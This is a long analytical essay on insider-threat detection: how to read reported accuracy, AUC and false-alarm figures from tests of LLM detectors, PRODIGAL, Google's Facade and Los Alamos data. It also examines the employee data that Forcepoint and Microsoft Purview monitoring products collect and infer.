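A false positive rate of 1 in 48 would mean about 208 false suspects among 10,000 harmless employees. The clean period behind that rate lasted at most 17 days, because even Jax began on day 18. If the company also had 10 real insiders and the model caught them all, fewer than 5% of the people it flagged would be threats. At Llama 3.3 70B's rate, about 8,100 of the harmless employees would be under suspicion.

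One false alarm among 48 people is also too little data to estimate a false positive rate. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real staff, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 11%, or from 5 to 1,100 false suspects in a workforce of 10,000. Small changes to the prompt also shifted the result. When Flynt rewrote Haiku's prompt in ordinary prose, Haiku flagged one more person, which doubled its false positive rate.

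The clean-period figures may not be a separate measurement. In the second stage, Llama 3.3 70B wrongly escalated 39 people, Maverick three, and most of the other models only one, Chris, which are the same numbers as in the first stage. If the test counted the same errors twice, the rate of 1 in 48 reflects how the models handled one hijacked account and is little evidence of how they perform in clean periods.

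The simulated logs also contain clues that real ones would lack. The sign-in to Chris's account has a field that links it to the earlier phone call and gives the number of minutes between them. The record of Jax moving his archive includes the day he began collecting files. All ten models pieced together both attacks, and these clues must have helped.

The test has other limits, most of which Flynt acknowledges. It covers one simulated company in one run. The published verdict scores cover only two threats because they leave out Jordan, whose single mistake can't meet the two-sign threshold. The verdict on one person, Chris, accounts for the difference between a perfect F1 of 1.0 and the 0.80 that the other eight models scored. One author designed the company, the attacks, the prompts and the scoring, but he has published the code, so others can check his work or generate a different company.

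### How accuracy and F1 mislead

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector judges correctly. When threats are rare, nearly all of the correct judgments are of harmless cases. In the previous section's company, with 10,000 staff and 10 real threats, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate is right about 9,898 people, so its accuracy is 98.98%. A detector that never flags anybody finds no threats but is right about 9,990 people, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.9%.

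*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models on 385 log messages, only four of which were threats. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average accuracy of 90% and GPT-4o 56%, but labelling every message harmless would have been more accurate than either. Sonnet's false alarms ranged from 35 to 42 across runs on identical data, so an employee could come under suspicion on one run and not on the next. False alarms were similar on a control set with no threats, where Sonnet flagged 45 of 385 messages and GPT-4o flagged 177. Both models found all four threats, but so few cases are weak evidence of how well they detect threats. The comparison between the models may also be unfair, since Sonnet had generated the log messages that it then judged.

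The same study reports an AUC of 0.994 for Sonnet and 0.960 for GPT-4o, which look high given their false positive rates of 10% and 45%. The paper's description of the calculation suggests this is because the scores depended on the correct answers. Each message's score was the model's confidence p if the message was actually a threat, and 1 − p if it was harmless. A model that was 90% confident in every verdict, right or wrong, would score every threat at 0.9 and every harmless message at 0.1, which gives a perfect AUC.

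F1 is usually a better measure than accuracy because it ignores harmless cases that the detector correctly left alone. It has the opposite weakness, which is that it rewards flagging everything when threats are common in the test data. If a share b of the cases are threats, a detector that flags them all has precision b and recall 1, so:

F1 of flagging everything = 2b / (1 + b)

At one threat in 1,000 cases this is 0.002. At 46% it is 0.63.

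In their test on CERT release 5.2, Alghamdi and colleagues saved computing time by using the longest burst of malicious activity for each of the 99 insiders, plus some harmless activity just before and after it. This gave 4,410 malicious and 5,161 harmless windows of ten events each, so 46% of the windows were malicious. Their best system reached an F1 of 0.64, but six of the eight versions they tried scored below 0.63, the score from flagging every window as malicious.

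These scores obscure a high rate of false alarms. One version with an F1 of 0.62 wrongly flagged 4,490 of the 5,161 harmless windows. The best version's precision of 48.6% and recall of 94.5% imply about 4,400 false flags, or 86% of the harmless windows. Its recall divided by its false positive rate (R / f in the previous section) is about 1.1, so an alert would raise the odds of a real threat by only about a tenth.

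Alghamdi and colleagues recognized this danger and also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a detector that gives every case the same answer and 1 for a perfect one. Their best system scored 0.146, slightly better than chance. They do not claim that their precision would hold in practice. All the windows in their sample, including the harmless ones, come from the 99 insiders. They did not test the other 1,901 employees, so the study cannot show how often the system would flag an innocent person.

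The researchers also gave the detector a good deal of help. They chose its 17 risk indicators to cover the attack scenarios in CERT's documentation, whereas an employer does not know in advance which scheme an insider will use. They told the second model in its prompt that malicious windows come in bursts, which is how they had picked the sample.

### What carries over to a real company

Some researchers treat CERT's simulated data as if it came from a real company. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation*, call it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", though they also call for tests on real company records. One version of their system had an F1 of 0.898 per person in their own simulation but only 0.675 on CERT, and they took the drop as confirmation that real settings are harder.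 Both datasets are simulated, however, and they gave the detector different information. In the researchers' own simulation, it used estimates of what each employee intended, drawn from the goals and plans that the program had assigned to the employees. CERT has only logs, as a real employer would.

On the CERT data, the system still raised 6.32 false alarms a day among 252 people, which would be about 250 a day in a workforce of 10,000. Its F1 score per user-day was only 0.088, because roughly 94% of the days it flagged were harmless. Its F1 per person was much higher, at 0.675, partly because insiders were so common in the data. The reported recall figures are consistent with 70 insiders among the 252 people, and with that many, flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.43.

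Kausar and colleagues also found that a detector can fail on emails unlike those it was trained on. They trained an email classifier on real messages from the energy company Enron and tested it on 2,000 invented emails about running buildings and equipment, 300 of them suspicious. It flagged none of them at the threshold that had worked best on the Enron messages, and all 2,000 at a very low threshold. Further training on the new kind of email raised F1 to 0.974, although both the training and the test emails came from templates. An employer could not easily repeat this step, because it would need hundreds of labelled examples of its own suspicious emails.

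Tests on invented companies are more useful for comparing detectors, since every detector runs on the same staff and attacks. But small differences in rank mean little. In *Chimera*'s tests, a detector that treats the workforce as a network of connected users came second of four on CERT, with an F1 of 0.935, and last on ChimeraLog, with an average of 0.70. Large differences are more likely to hold in other tests. A model that flags 39 of 48 harmless employees in a simulation would probably be a poor choice anywhere. A buyer can also check other products for specific errors such as the failure to clear Chris.

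Tests on artificial company data cannot show what precision an employer should expect, because the designer of the data decides how many employees are threats. Bayes' theorem can correct for the base rate, but the calculation still needs a false positive rate. In artificial data, that rate depends on how many harmless events, such as tenders, night shifts and forgotten passwords, the designer included.

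## Tests on real company records with simulated attackers

Researchers can add simulated attacks to a real company's records, so that they don't have to invent the harmless employees. The innocent activity that a detector might flag, such as tenders, night shifts and forgotten passwords, is then real. This gives a far better idea of how many false alarms the detector would raise, but it requires a company willing to give access to its logs. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues observe in *Insider-threat detection* that hardly anyone has shown how well these tools work in real environments, so they tested their own system at three multinational companies.

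Published details of two other projects, PRODIGAL and Facade, show what an analyst would have found. PRODIGAL is a US military research project whose first results date from 2013. Google has used Facade on its own staff since 2018.

### An AUC of 0.979 in practice

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for PRODIGAL, and the contractor SAIC built it with four universities. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe the set-up in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. A company whose name is secret supplied the records of about 5,500 employees. Commercial monitoring software on their computers logged sign-ins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web visits. It recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, or 5.5 million a day in total.

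A separate red team, led by the CERT that made the artificial dataset, wrote attacks based on known cases. It added the attackers' actions to the records of real employees in suitable jobs, and the researchers received the answers only after producing their results. In the main attack, one employee recruits two colleagues over chat and email to copy technical files to removable drives so the three can start a rival company. In October 2012 the red team planted two such groups, six people in all, with activity on 44 user-days.

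The detector with the AUC of 0.979 used a classifier trained to tell real days from artificial ones. It described each user-day by 83 features, each expressed as a percentile of that employee's own days. It generated the artificial days by drawing each feature separately, so one of them might combine heavy printing with hardly any file use, a mixture that no real employee shows. A real day that resembled the artificial ones received a high anomaly score.

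An analyst starts at the top of the list and stops when time runs out, so they can miss days with planted attacks even when the AUC is 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1. In *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, Young, Goldberg and colleagues report how many of those days ranked high enough for an analyst to check. The last column is calculated from their counts.

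| User-days reviewed | Planted days found | Harmless days per planted day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2 of 44 | 24 |
| 100 | 2 of 44 | 49 |
| 500 | 5 of 44 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 11 of 44 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 37 of 44 | 134 |

The counts were low despite the high AUC because the list was so long. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, a later paper by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, reports that the project analysed about 150,000 user-days that month. With an AUC of 0.979, the detector ranked about 2.1% of the harmless days, or some 3,150, above the average planted one. It was still far better than chance, since 5,000 days picked at random would have included only one or two planted ones. But 5,000 reviews a month is about 160 a day. A team that reviewed ten a day would have covered 310 and found between two and five of the 44 planted days.

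In the ranking by that month's best detector, apparently a later version of the same one, the highest-ranked days with planted activity from the two conspiracies were 13th and 17th. An analyst working down the list would have reached both plots after only 15 harmless days. Those two days may have been enough, because the researchers expected further analysis of who dealt with whom to expose the accomplices. This is a good result and the best argument for ranking staff in this way. But it depends on the analyst recognising the planted actions, which made up only about half a percent of each conspirator's activity that month. In a month without a plot, all of the first 17 days would be harmless.

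### Better detectors with worse scores

Young and colleagues also tested a detector for one scheme, in which a ringleader gets others to steal a few files each. The detector added each employee's file activity to that of the people they messaged, compared the total with that of staff whose files suggested a management role, and counted suspicious phrases in chats. The researchers designed it from published cases without knowing what the red team would plant.

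| Detector and month | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General, September | 0.970 | 2 of 98 | 3 | 72 |
| Ringleader, September | 0.806 | 9 of 98 | 43 | 48 |
| General, October | 0.979 | 2 of 44 | 5 | 37 |
| Ringleader, October | 0.789 | 6 of 44 | 12 | 15 |

In September the ringleader detector put 43 planted days in the top 500 and the general detector put only three there, but a buyer comparing AUCs would have chosen the general one. The AUC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. Moving a planted day from position 60,000 to position 10,000 raises it ten times as much as moving one from 5,000 to 50, although no analyst would read as far as position 10,000. The two AUCs are also not strictly comparable, because the ringleader detector's AUC leaves out 33 of September's planted days, which it skipped because they did not fit its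 assumptions. Its lead in the top 500 still holds despite this difference.

Buying the specialised detector is not enough, because nobody knows which scheme the next thief will use. Another PRODIGAL detector, built to detect theft of intellectual property, was tested on three thefts by screenshot that the red team had planted. Its AUC was 0.98 on one of them and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on the other two. A detector for unusual web use also ranked days no better than chance in 2012, because the planted thieves hardly used the web. Senator and colleagues rightly concluded that such scores are only as good as the attacks testers thought to plant.

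The PRODIGAL team therefore combined many detectors into one ranking. Goldberg and colleagues tested the combination on 16 months of records with 54 planted instances of 28 schemes. Its average AUC was 0.85, close to that of whichever single detector turned out best each month. Among 150,000 user-days, an AUC of 0.85 means that about 22,500 harmless days rank above the average planted one. The figure of 0.979 came from the best daily detector, picked afterwards, in October 2012, which seems to have been the easiest month because the combination also did best then.

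Senator and colleagues wrote that the system was not yet ready for deployment, and Goldberg and colleagues wrote that the AUC may be a poor measure for rare threats. They also noted that nobody knew whether the company had real malicious insiders. The tests counted all genuine activity as legitimate, so a real thief found among the 5,500 would have counted as a false alarm. Malicious insiders are rare enough that this can hardly have changed the counts much, but the PRODIGAL tests measured only the detection of planted attacks.

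### How Facade learns from harmless activity

Google's Facade trains on mismatched examples that resemble PRODIGAL's artificial days, but they mix people and files instead of features. If Ines opens a pump drawing and Omar, in payroll, opens a salary table, Facade treats both events as normal and the swapped pairs, such as Omar with the pump drawing, as suspicious. It makes ten mismatches for every real event and trains the network to distinguish real events from mismatches. It uses a year of records on documents, database tables and internal websites, and leaves out anything that more than 2,000 people open in a day.

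Some mismatches are plausible, so the software labels normal behaviour as suspicious, for example when it swaps two buyers on the same team. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that such errors do not change the ranking in an idealised case with unlimited data. When they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the suspicious examples, detection even seemed to improve.

Training on activity that is presumed harmless carries the opposite risk, that the software learns to treat misconduct as normal. To measure this risk, the researchers copied the events of a simulated attack into the training records. With up to four copies, Facade could still pick out attack events while flagging only one event in 100,000. With 256 copies, it did worse than random. A single past thief would therefore do little damage to the model. But if half a department habitually looked up customers without a work reason, the software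 would probably learn to treat that as part of the job.

Single odd events are poor material for an analyst, who would have to jump from one stranger's work to another's all day. Facade therefore also scores people. It takes everything an employee did in the past seven days, sorts similar actions into clusters, and adds up the highest anomaly score in each cluster:

score of a person = sum over clusters of the highest event score in the cluster

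Suppose Ines's 340 drawings form one cluster and the strangest of them scores 0.9. Her total is 0.9, because the other 339 add nothing. A colleague who opened one document in each of four unrelated projects, with each document scoring 0.6, gets 2.4 and ranks well above her. This method suits a search for people who look for secrets across the company. It also keeps employees from ranking high merely because one web page triggers hundreds of requests. When the researchers instead used the sum, average or maximum of all the event scores, analysts needed to audit orders of magnitude more people to find as many attackers. The drawback is that the number of files someone takes from one place hardly affects the total, so an employer worried about bulk copying would need another tool.

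### Fifteen volunteers at Google

Google tested the system with 15 full-time employees, most of them software engineers and all interested in security. For two weeks they used their normal access to look for secrets outside their usual area of work. Each chose a target from a list: the workings of a media-sharing platform, unreleased hardware, AI research or security research. They could work together but could not take data out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 logged events to the attacks. The rest of the data came from the real activity of more than 100,000 employees, plus temporary staff and contractors.

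Kantchelian and colleagues report false positive rates of 0.0003% for single events and less than 0.01% for people. The table shows the work these rates imply, assuming 10 billion events a year, and the attacks found at each rate.

| What analysts audit | Share audited | Audits a year | Attack activity found |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Single events | 0.0003% | 30,000 | The highest-ranked attack event of 980 |
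| Single events | 0.001% | 100,000 | 4 events, all aimed at hardware |
| Single events | 0.01% | 1 million | Almost 10% of the hardware events; 3 of 4 targets |
| Ten people a day | Under 0.01% a day | Up to 3,650 | 3 to 4 of 15 attackers |

The rate of 0.0003% thus describes the point at which the first attack event appears. In *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) measured this rate on a shortened log that keeps one access per person and resource in each two-hour period. That log has about 10 billion events a year, so the rate comes to about 80 flagged events a day. The paper's summary quotes the rate but also mentions "billions of events daily", and applying the rate to that total would wrongly imply thousands of flagged events a day. Google did not want to review events one by one even at the lower volume, and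 the researchers call continuous auditing of single events prohibitively expensive.

Auditing people is much more practical. Ten audits a day are few for a company of 100,000 employees, and they found 20% to 27% of the 15 attackers. That makes 140 audits over two weeks, so analysts would have looked at 34 to 46 harmless people for each attacker they found. Auditing 140 employees at random would most likely have found no attackers.

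At this daily rate, Facade's analysts would examine 3,650 employees in a year, or 3.65% of a workforce of 100,000, if every audit concerned a new person. The actual number is probably lower, because analysts skip anyone they have audited in the past seven days but may audit the same people again later, since people's ranks change slowly. Google says that it checks whether certain categories of employees are over-represented among those flagged, but it has published no figures.

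Fifteen attackers in a fortnight is also a high rate. If Google had 15 real attackers in a year, each as easy to find as the volunteers, the same programme would catch three or four of them in up to 3,650 audits, or about one per 1,000 audits.

Kantchelian and colleagues accept low recall to keep the workload manageable for analysts. This is sensible for what they call a last line of defence, behind access controls and fixed rules. A system that found 12 of the 15 but produced more alerts than analysts could review would catch fewer in practice. But it means Google's staff and customers should expect Facade to miss most insiders of the kind it was built to catch.

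### The perfect analyst and the ordinary thief

The figure of three or four attackers is right only if analysts recognise every attacker they audit, which nobody tested. The experiment counted an attacker as caught if their name was among the day's ten while they were attacking. If analysts recognised only half of these attackers, they would catch about two in 15.

Analysts may find it hard to recognise an attack. Many of the volunteers' actions were as innocent as looking up a colleague in the staff directory, and Kantchelian and colleagues admit that neither Facade nor an analyst could easily connect these with an attack. An analyst who sees a software engineer reading hardware plans still has to find out whether anyone asked for it, and a real thief would have an explanation ready. However, analysts would not have to recognise every event, because an audit that found one clearly suspicious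 event would prompt an investigation into the rest.

More seriously, Facade cannot detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work. An engineer who steals the designs of the product she is building opens the same files as her colleagues, so her score stays low. The researchers acknowledge this and say that Google relies on other defences against such theft.

This gap matters because it covers a common kind of theft. Young and colleagues, summarising case studies, write that people who steal intellectual property generally take what they see as their own work, from a current or former project, and use it to start a company or give it to a new employer. The Google volunteers were told to look outside their own area, which is the conduct Facade was designed to detect. The recall of 20% to 27% therefore does not apply to people who steal what they work on, for whom it is presumably much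 lower.

Kantchelian and colleagues also concede that attackers who understand the system could lower their own scores somewhat, but think the attempt might attract attention.

### Two later tests at Los Alamos

Outside researchers cannot repeat Google's test because the company has released Facade's code but not its records. Researchers can instead use sign-in records that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2015. These cover 58 days of activity on its real network and mark the sign-ins made by a red team, which the laboratory's 2017 release does not. Two papers from November 2026 used the 2015 records, and both reported poor results.

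In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo tested a method on which they had filed a patent application. It compares each user with their own past and with similar users. They took the ten highest-scoring user-days on each of 16 days, 160 in all, and found seven of the red team's 60 user-days among them. The method's AUC was 0.73. A simpler detector that looked only at counts, such as the number of sign-ins and failures, had an AUC of 0.76 and found 11. With a candour rare among researchers testing their own product in this field, they conclude that "almost every alert is a false alarm" and do not claim that their method beats existing ones.

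Here too, which method does better depends on whether we count days or accounts. The seven days that the patented method found came from only two of the 47 attacked accounts. A simple rule that ranked people by how many computers they had signed in to for the first time found only three days, but they came from three different accounts.

The precision of 4.4%, or seven in 160, overstates the method's performance because, to save computing, the researchers kept every attacked account but only a tenth of the others. If the missing users had triggered false alarms at the same rate, precision would probably have been below 1%. A second stage, meant to name the type of threat, made the results worse. In a separate run with a threshold aimed at ten alerts a day, the method again flagged seven red-team days, but the second stage labelled six of them as expected activity. It was trained on artificial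 attacks, so it may not have recognised real ones.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports much worse results on real records than on simulated ones. In its simulated company, the best way of combining signals found 81% of the attacks that spread across several systems, with no more than ten false positives a day. On the Los Alamos records, with the same limit, its detectors found red-team activity only once. The comparison is harsh because Los Alamos supplied only sign-in records, while the simulation supplied 35 kinds of log, plus tables linking people to devices. Real employers presumably have an amount of data somewhere between the two.

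Neither test provides much evidence about dishonest employees. The red team at Los Alamos imitated compromised accounts, and sign-in records would not show what an employee with legitimate access copied after signing in.

### Why real insiders may differ

Fifteen people are too few to estimate recall precisely. Catching three or four of the 15 would be compatible with a true recall anywhere between 4% and 55%, even if Google's volunteers were a random sample of real insiders. The real uncertainty is greater because they were not a random sample and some of them worked together.

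PRODIGAL planted more attacks, and more kinds of attack, but its red team based them on documented cases, which somebody had discovered. Insiders who were never caught may behave differently, so a test based on discovered cases will tend to overstate recall. The red team also kept each attack within one calendar month. CERT had found that two-thirds of known schemes take less than a month, so the test excluded the slower third, in which an employee who copies two files a week for a year may never have an unusual day.

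The way researchers plant an attack can also make it easier to find. PRODIGAL's red team added the theft to an employee's real working day without removing any of the usual work, whereas a real thief may do less of something else to make time. But real thieves may also become nervous, fall out with colleagues or start looking for another job, which might give an analyst more evidence. Google's volunteers risked nothing if a colleague noticed them, and they stopped before the stage where a real thief would copy and remove the secrets. Some of these differences make real insiders harder to catch than planted ones and others make them easier, so nobody can correct the measured recall by a fixed amount.

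Some evidence suggests that Facade catches real attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues report that, within weeks of its introduction, it uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected, including early reconnaissance for an attack. They do not say how many events there were or how many audits it took to find them.

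## What the products collect and infer about employees

Google's Facade ignores the contents of the documents that employees open. Products on sale to other employers can collect far more, including messages, screen recordings and performance reviews. In a study published by Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna, in August 2024, Christl documented the insider-threat products that Forcepoint and Microsoft offered.

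He worked from manuals, training videos and marketing material, which don't show how employers use the products in practice. They are also weak evidence that the software can detect things like an employee's debts, because vendors have a reason to exaggerate. Some of the findings are also old. He studied Forcepoint mainly between 2021 and 2023, and Everfox, formerly Forcepoint's government business, now appears to sell the products he examined. His findings on Microsoft date from early 2024.

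### What Forcepoint offered to detect

Forcepoint's behaviour analytics could draw on sign-ins, files, web searches, emails, chats, transcribed phone calls, printing, building badges and location data. It could also use performance reviews from personnel systems, and criminal history or signs of money trouble from public records. A companion product logged typing and could replay an employee's screen as a video.

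The software scored employees on ready-made models. Many of these concerned data theft or hacked accounts, but others concerned mood, money and loyalty.

| What the model was meant to detect | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | Words from a list that included "anger", "disappointed" and "mockery" |
| Intention to leave | Emailing a CV or searching for a job |
| Financial distress | Messages that suggested money trouble |
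| Decreased productivity | A lot of time spent on tasks unrelated to work |
| Fewer contacts | Talking to fewer colleagues than before |
| Whistleblowing | Contact with media organisations and signs of willingness to leak |

Some of these signals are crude. An engineer who writes that a customer was disappointed with a pump seal has used a word from the list, and people may talk to fewer colleagues because a deadline is near. In a promotional video, Forcepoint showed the software monitoring an airport employee suspected of drug trafficking. He had looked up how to smuggle drugs through airport security and been denied entry at a badge-controlled door. The software also labelled one of his emails as a sign of financial risk and trafficking logistics because it contained words such as "debt" and "package". Taken together, the evidence in the video is persuasive, but an email about a student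 loan and a late parcel could contain the same two words.

Forcepoint grouped the whistleblowing model with corporate espionage under "illicit" behaviour, although telling a journalist about wrongdoing can be lawful. Even if the model were perfectly accurate, it could harm people who had done nothing wrong.

Forcepoint's web filter also put sites about health, religion, abortion and worker organisations into a category called "productivity loss". An employer who only wanted to track wasted time could end up with a record of who was ill or interested in a union. Forcepoint said monitoring with its behaviour analytics "should include all employees at a company".

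IBM also said its software for financial firms could detect anger, disgust, joy, sadness and fear in staff conversations. Teramind, a smaller company, openly combines risk scores with rankings of how productive employees are.

### Microsoft's product in 2024 and 2026

Microsoft probably matters more, because many employers already use its office software and can add the monitoring to it. Christl found that in early 2024 its Insider Risk Management product, part of the Purview suite, could use records of files, printing, browsing, emails, meetings and building badges, along with personnel data. Another Purview product, Communication Compliance, scanned emails, chats and transcripts of recorded meetings. Microsoft supplied 59 ready-made classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, from threats and bribery to meeting notes.

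Microsoft calls poor reviews and demotions triggering events, and under some policies the software starts to score employees only after such an event. Suppose Ines and another buyer each download 340 drawings, but only Ines has had a poor review. A policy triggered by poor reviews scores her download and ignores her colleague's, unless another policy covers him. Everyone caught under this policy will have had a poor review, which could persuade the company that it was right to watch such people.

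Microsoft's older guide *Create insider risk management policies* lists a policy template called "Data leaks by disgruntled users". Microsoft now calls these people "risky users", but a poor performance review or a demotion can still bring an employee under the policy.

| Feature | Early 2024, according to Christl | 2026, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Offensive language could add to a risk score | Threatening, harassing or discriminatory messages can start the scoring |
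| Screen recording | Available for chosen employees | Still available, including on offline devices |
| File contents | Investigators could read files linked to a case | Investigators can preview files before anyone opens a case |
| Use of chatbots | Communication Compliance could scan prompts | Insider Risk Management has its own policy for risky AI use |
| First sorting of alerts | Analysts | An AI agent, if the employer switches it on |

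The product also scores AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Microsoft automatically deploys a policy for agents hosted on two of its platforms, but administrators have to opt in to policies for people.

Microsoft (2025) says its agent for sorting alerts became generally available in late 2025. The agent weighs how data moved, how the employee communicates, and personnel information such as a change of role. Analysts also see the person's role, last working date and earlier alerts, according to a Microsoft employee posting as MSlotwinski (2026). Microsoft lists the employee's existing risk level among the factors that set an alert's priority. That level is based on the employee's activity, so a single odd download could count twice, once in the alert and again in its priority.

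Microsoft says that during its preview the agent analysed file contents only in SharePoint, a document store, and did not analyse alerts that contained only email or device activity, such as copying files to a USB stick. Microsoft tells customers to check those alerts by hand, but a busy team may be tempted to check only the ones the agent marked as needing attention.

### The case for collecting so much

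Microsoft (2020) launched the product with the sales claim that insider risk is increasingly the biggest challenge security chiefs face. Security chiefs seem to take the job seriously and to find it uncomfortable. In interviews by the researcher Joseph Da Silva, which Christl cites, they said it was hard to balance inspection against surveillance, and they saw themselves as doing a kind of policing.

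The best argument for broad collection is that a single source of data is seldom conclusive. Microsoft's *Insider risk management overview* promotes combining file activity, the tone of messages, unusual behaviour and resignation dates to find patterns that manual methods might miss. The Los Alamos tests support part of this argument, because detectors that had only sign-in records found very little.

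More data can also clear an innocent person. If an employee's badge records show that she was in the office while her account was signing in from another city, somebody has probably stolen her password. Microsoft says screen recordings can similarly show that an action only looked risky out of context.

These arguments are much stronger for records of devices and access than for guesses about mood, debt or job-hunting, which are common among people who never steal anything. Suppose 60% of thieves search for a new job in a given year, but so do 20% of other staff. A job search then triples the odds that an employee is a thief, from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the employer responded by scoring job-hunters more aggressively, and this raised their false positive rate from 1% to 3% while recall stayed at 80%, about 7% of alerts on them would be right. That is the same precision as for the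 whole workforce at the 1% rate, so the company would have learned its employees' plans without making its alerts more accurate.

### From catching thieves to policing conduct

A company can start monitoring for a narrow purpose and widen it through small changes, mostly to settings. For example, Ines's employer might buy Microsoft's product to stop departing staff from taking drawings to competitors.

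The policy for departing staff needs resignation dates, so the company connects its personnel system. The same connector can also import demotions, improvement plans, performance ratings and the date an employee learned of a poor rating, if the company chooses to include them. The company's risk scores can then use data from performance reviews, which it collected to decide on pay and promotion.

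Insider-threat products can also use employees' messages. Microsoft (2024) announced that customers could use signals from Communication Compliance in their policies against data theft and leaks. It reasoned that risky activity often accompanies "counterproductive workplace behavior", so messages could help reveal intent. A rude email that Communication Compliance flagged to protect colleagues from harassment can therefore make its sender seem more likely to steal data.

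An employer can train a new classifier on as few as 50 examples of the text it wants to find. In 2022 Microsoft announced a classifier for messages about leaving the company, then dropped it after a public outcry. As Christl points out, an employer could still build something similar. It could also train a classifier on 50 messages in which staff complain about pay or discuss a union. Such a classifier might work badly, but it would still give the employer a list of employees' names.

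The company could then put those people on a watchlist. In early 2024, Microsoft's security product Sentinel, which gathers logs from across a company, offered ready-made watchlists, including one for employees who had been dismissed or were about to be. Employers could also make their own lists from search results. Sentinel could search up to seven years of logs, so an investigator could review what employees had done long before anyone suspected them.

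Finally, the score can restrict an employee's actions. Insider Risk Management's adaptive protection feature passes an employee's risk level to other Microsoft products, which can stop the person from sharing sensitive files outside the company, copying them to the clipboard or opening certain applications. This may prevent a theft while an analyst is still reading the alert. But a false alarm can also hinder an employee's work before anyone has questioned them. If this leads to a poor performance review, the review can become a reason to watch them more closely.

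No step in this sequence is absurd by itself. Harassment does harm, and blocking a suspicious transfer for an hour does less damage than losing a trade secret. The sequence also does not prove that employers take these steps. Christl's most serious example, a 2020 Amazon job advertisement for an analyst to track labour organising, shows what one employer intended but does not mention these products.

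At the launch in 2020, Microsoft already named breaches of codes of conduct alongside theft of intellectual property, so "function creep" also doesn't quite describe its own plans. The purpose changes mainly for employees whose employer told them that the software was there to protect drawings.

### Who controls the score

The employer sets the threshold for alerts and decides which policies to run and whom they cover. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes "risk score boosters", which give extra weight to certain activity, and quick policies, whose conditions are set automatically from an analysis of the company's data. An employer that accepts these defaults lets Microsoft decide much of what counts as suspicious.

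Microsoft also encourages customers to monitor more. Christl found that it gave organisations a "compliance score" and awarded up to 12 points for setting up Insider Risk Management and up to 9 for Communication Compliance. In one sample report, a scan of 23,000 employees found "potential data leak activities" by 1.3% of them, or about 300 people, and Microsoft recommended a policy to watch for leaks. The arithmetic in Section 2 suggests that nearly all such people would be doing their jobs. *Microsoft Purview*, a notice from the IT firm itelio, describes a newer panel that shows administrators which policies they are missing and is planned for rollout in June and July 2026. An employer with too many false alarms would find advice to switch a policy off just as useful.

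Even the employer may not know exactly what it controls, because Microsoft's descriptions conflict. In its training material, Microsoft explains how to give the alert-sorting agent instructions in plain language, for example to focus on design documents shared after a resignation. Elsewhere, Microsoft says that only its data loss prevention agent accepts such instructions. In its 2025 announcement, it described these instructions as temporarily disabled.

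Analysts and investigators see the score, and may also see a lot of information unrelated to the suspected offence. In one of Microsoft's sample cases, about possible theft of intellectual property, the employee's record included visits to gambling and "cult" websites. The software can also notify an employee's manager automatically.

Christl lists no role for the employee under suspicion. Employees may receive a reminder of the rules, or a message that the software has blocked an action, but neither includes their score or instructions for challenging it. An analyst can dismiss an alert without speaking to the employee, which spares them an unpleasant conversation but gives them no chance to correct a mistake in the file. If dismissed alerts stay in the history that analysts see, a false alarm that Ines never heard about could count against her next time. Whether she can demand to see the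 record depends on the law where she works.

### What the safeguards prevent

Microsoft names four protections for employees: pseudonyms, access limited by role, audit logs, and a requirement that administrators opt in. The opt-in records only the employer's consent. The other three offer employees some protection, as does limiting the policies to a few people.

Pseudonyms such as "AnonyIS8-978" make it harder for an analyst to favor a friend or pursue a rival, and Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* says they can make reviews more objective. But an analyst who sees a buyer's role and last working date can easily guess the name if only one buyer is leaving. Employees' writing can also identify them, and according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management*, Microsoft planned to start letting analysts read employees' chatbot prompts in May 2026, even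 when names are hidden.

Pseudonyms also do not stop an employer from choosing a person first and then looking for an offence. In a related Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, an administrator who suspects someone can look up that person's pseudonym and use it to investigate them. In Insider Risk Management, the employer can turn pseudonyms off.

Role-based access can stop the analyst who sorts alerts from reading the messages behind them, and stop both the analyst and the investigator from changing the policies. This makes casual snooping harder. But administrators assign the roles, and Microsoft suggested putting everybody in a single group with access to almost everything as the "easiest way to quickly get started". The roles also no longer restrict who can read data once somebody exports it. As of April 2024, Christl could find no option in Sentinel to hide names, although Sentinel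 can receive alerts from the products that do hide them.

Audit logs are probably the strongest of these safeguards. They record who looked at an employee's activity and who changed a policy, so an investigator who looks up a former partner leaves a trace. Christl found that nobody could disable the log for Insider Risk Management. But the log deters misuse only if someone reads it, and the reader normally works for the employer. If the managing director orders a search for union supporters, the search will appear in the log as authorised work. Christl therefore wants employee representatives or independent outsiders to do the auditing.

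Monitoring fewer people prevents more harm than the other safeguards, as long as the limit stays in place, because software cannot produce a false alarm about someone it does not score. An employer could monitor only the 50 people who can open the most valuable designs. itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Purview* describes controls that let administrators include or exclude particular users and groups. The same administrators can widen the scope again or exempt the directors. Software that compares employees with their peers also needs data on those peers, so it may build profiles of people the employer does not mean to investigate. Microsoft now also offers reports, still in preview, that let investigators examine a chosen person's activity without placing that person under any policy.

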